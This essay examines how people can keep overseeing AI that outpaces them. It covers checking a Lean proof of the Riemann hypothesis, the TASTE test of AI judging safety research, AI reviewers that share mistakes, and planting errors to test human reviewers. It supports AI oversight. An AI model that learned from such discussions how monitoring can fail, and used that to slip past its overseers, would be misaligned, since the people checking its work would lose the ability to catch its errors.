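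People still had to judge whether the theorem that Lean had verified was the Riemann hypothesis. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in the file, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone defined the zeta function by its best-known formula, 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s and so on forever. This sum has a finite value only when the real part of s is greater than 1, and the function has no zeros there. The statement that all its zeros have real part 1/2 would then be true only because it has no zeros. A proof checker would accept a short proof of that statement, even though the Riemann hypothesis would remain unproved.

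To rule out such mistakes, a person has to read the statement and the definitions it relies on, down to what Lean means by a complex number. They also have to check that the proof adds no assumptions of its own, and Lean can list the assumptions it uses. They still have to trust the checker, though repeating the check with separately written software makes an undetected bug less likely. Lean's shared library already had a statement of the hypothesis, which people wrote before there was a proof, and it is only a line or two long.

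So people had to check perhaps a few pages of definitions instead of 17 million lines, and many people had already examined most of those definitions. Checking them takes some training in number theory and in Lean, but far less talent than proving the theorem. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein (November 2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also reports that computer checks confirmed the result and that a 76,000-line version was posted on 25 November. At ten seconds a line, a person could read that version in under a month, though they wouldn't necessarily understand it.

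This is strong evidence that people can oversee work they could not have done, when somebody can state exactly what they want and a program can test whether they have got it. Some software comes close to meeting these conditions, although tests usually cover only the cases somebody thought of. Most decisions that people would want to oversee cannot be specified that precisely. No formal statement captures a good treatment for an elderly patient with three illnesses, or a safe plan for training the next AI model, so the supervisor has to judge the answer directly.

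### Using AI to judge AI

Where no proof checker exists, another AI might do the checking. Many AI safety researchers hope to automate much of their own research this way, because AI may advance faster than humans can study its risks. An automated researcher would need to tell promising ideas from poor ones.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could predict which research proposals human researchers prefer. They had a Claude model write 135 proposals for safety research, then asked ten human researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field to score them. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored one at least two points higher than the other on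 a five-point scale. The model has to pick the one that the researcher preferred.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Baig and colleagues estimate that other human researchers would get 77 percent. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance, and the other models' scores were consistent with guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026) and found that two newer models scored near chance and one below it.

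Some of the models' mistakes look fixable. The models tended to favor a proposal for answering the question it was written for, a criterion the researchers had been told not to focus on. Fable 5 got 69 percent right when the two proposals answered different questions, which implies it got only about a quarter right when they answered the same one. Swapping the order of the two proposals could shift a model's stated confidence by up to 25 percentage points.

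The result for people is worrying too. Before they discussed the proposals, the researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance. Discussing the proposals and counting only strongly confident judgments raised this to 68 percent. The 77 percent figure applies to the clearest cases, after most of those on which people were unsure had been removed. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes for each proposal and the models could not search the web, so neither had a fair chance to form a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked, so the researchers may also have preferred the worse idea in some pairs.

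TASTE therefore gives a reason not to let AI choose safety research projects yet, but it is weaker evidence about what AI can do as an assistant. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, software and radiologists together found more cancers than radiologists alone. Doctors could trust that result because biopsies and later check-ups showed who had cancer. An AI reviewer is easiest to trust where people can compare its verdicts with what happened. That comparison is harder in safety research, which often concerns systems that don't exist yet.

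When AI reviews AI, the reviewer also needs checking. Two models trained on similar data may make the same mistake, and their agreement would then look like confirmation. People can reduce this risk by using models from different companies and by testing each reviewer on cases with known answers. Putting those cases together takes fewer people than reviewing everything by hand, but they need at least as much expertise.

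### When AI outruns the experts

Even people who keep all their skills may be unable to keep up with the AI they oversee. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes Alpöge, who says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". More practice would hardly have changed that. An AI's speed alone can make it impossible to supervise. If an AI agent made 1,000 changes to a program in an hour, an engineer who spent 30 seconds on each would need more than eight hours to review them.

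Human skill is therefore not enough for oversight, but it may still be necessary. People already supervise experts who know more than they do. A hospital's managers can't perform heart surgery, but they can compare death rates among different surgeons' patients, allow for how ill the patients were, and ask another surgeon about a suspicious case. This kind of supervision requires some medical knowledge, a good grasp of statistics, and honest records. It works less well when results take decades to appear, and it fails when the first serious mistake can't be undone.

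A loss of skill does most harm where AI still makes mistakes that a well-practised person would catch and a test would not. There are probably few such mistakes left in school mathematics, but many more in medicine, law and the design of large software systems. If such mistakes become rare there too, human checks will prevent less harm, and people will have to rely more on records of results, limits on what AI systems may do, and the ability to turn them off.

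Once reviewers can no longer assess an AI's decisions, asking them to approve each one may do more harm than good. If they approve decisions anyway, they slow the process and give others the false impression that someone has checked. An organization that keeps people in this role should at least find out whether they ever catch errors.

### Understanding as a goal in itself

Human skill may also be worth keeping for reasons unrelated to oversight. On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The 25 signatories accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but they objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They think this harms mathematics because mathematicians really want understanding, and a solution is only a proxy for it.

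The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, ten weeks later, made their point easier to see. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but they can't learn why from a proof checker's approval. Knowing why is often more useful, since the ideas in a proof can help with other problems. People may still learn those ideas from the proof, and Claude may help explain them, as AI already does for some of the graduate students in Brandenberger's survey. But this will work only if some people can still follow the explanation.

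The medalists have an interest in preserving the kind of work that made them famous. Their declaration is also about mathematics, where understanding has always been a large part of the purpose, whereas a patient who needs a drug cares whether it works, not whether any chemist understands it. Still, the declaration identifies a loss that better oversight would not repair. Russell has a similar view of society as a whole. He thinks a future in which machines run everything and people have little knowledge or purpose would be a disaster, even if the machines never failed.

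### Which skills to keep, and how many people need them

People can oversee AI without keeping every skill it takes over, but they need to be able to say precisely what they want and notice when a test or a formal statement doesn't match it. Where there is no good test, they need to know the field well enough to recognize a plausible answer that is wrong. They also need to know how to measure an AI system's record and how to carry on safely if they turn it off. The number of people who need these skills depends mostly on how often someone has to make a fresh judgement.

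| What people oversee | What they have to be able to do | Who needs the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | Tell whether the statement and definitions mean what they should | A few independent specialists in each field |
| Software written by AI | Decide what the program must do, write tests, and spot a dangerous design | At least one experienced person on each team |
| Diagnoses and legal advice | Notice that a plausible answer doesn't fit this case | Every practitioner who makes the final decision |
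| Aircraft, power grids and hospitals | Run the essential parts by hand, or shut them down safely | Enough people for every shift |
| Public decisions about AI | Weigh evidence and rival experts' claims | Officials, journalists and a large part of the public |

A small group can check theorems for the whole world, because once a theorem has been checked, everyone can use it. But each patient is a new case, so a dozen excellent doctors can't check diagnoses for a whole country.

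Maintaining a small group of specialists is cheap but easy to neglect. If a field needs 100 people who can check AI's work, and each stays for 30 years, it has to replace three or four a year. If half of all trainees drop out or aren't good enough, it needs about seven new trainees a year, which any rich country could afford. But the makers of Fogbank were also a small group, and the United States let their knowledge lapse because nobody needed it for some years. The supply of junior experts may also run short if employers each wait for others to pay for the training.

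*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes ways to build practice into ordinary work. A system that divides tasks between people and AI would sometimes give a person a task that AI could do more efficiently, purely to maintain that person's skill. Reviewers would have to explain their decisions in writing, or list in advance the ways a plan might fail, which makes it harder to approve something without thinking. The system would also choose tasks for junior staff based on what they needed to learn next, since watching an AI agent work is too passive to teach them much. These are proposals, not experimental results, but they fit what is known about learning from effort. People will be slower and will sometimes make mistakes, so the practice tasks should be ones where mistakes are easy to fix.

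Some of Anthropic's engineers already practice on their own by occasionally solving a problem without Claude, even when they know Claude could do it. Experience in aviation suggests that people don't practice much when it is left up to them, since pilots at some large airlines fly by hand for only a few minutes a flight even though the FAA encourages hand flying. Employers who depend on a skill will probably have to schedule practice and test the result.

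The most direct test of oversight is to plant mistakes and count how many the reviewers find. Airport security does this with software that adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of ordinary bags and records whether the screener notices. A hospital could plant errors in diagnoses written by AI, and a software company could plant them in AI-written code, as long as someone removed the errors before they did harm. If newer staff missed more of them than earlier staff had at the same stage, the employer would know that its oversight was weakening before a real failure.

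Brookings' *Repaying the inheritance* (2026) argues that governments should act early, because today's gains from AI depend on people who built their expertise before the tools existed. Once those people are gone, fewer people will know how to rebuild the training. It recommends public involvement in developing AI tools that support learning instead of replacing it. Governments can also require practice and testing for the licences of doctors, pilots and engineers. They can't do the same for most adults, who need no licence to vote or to take advice from a chatbot, so much of the general knowledge that people bring to public decisions about AI will have to come from school.
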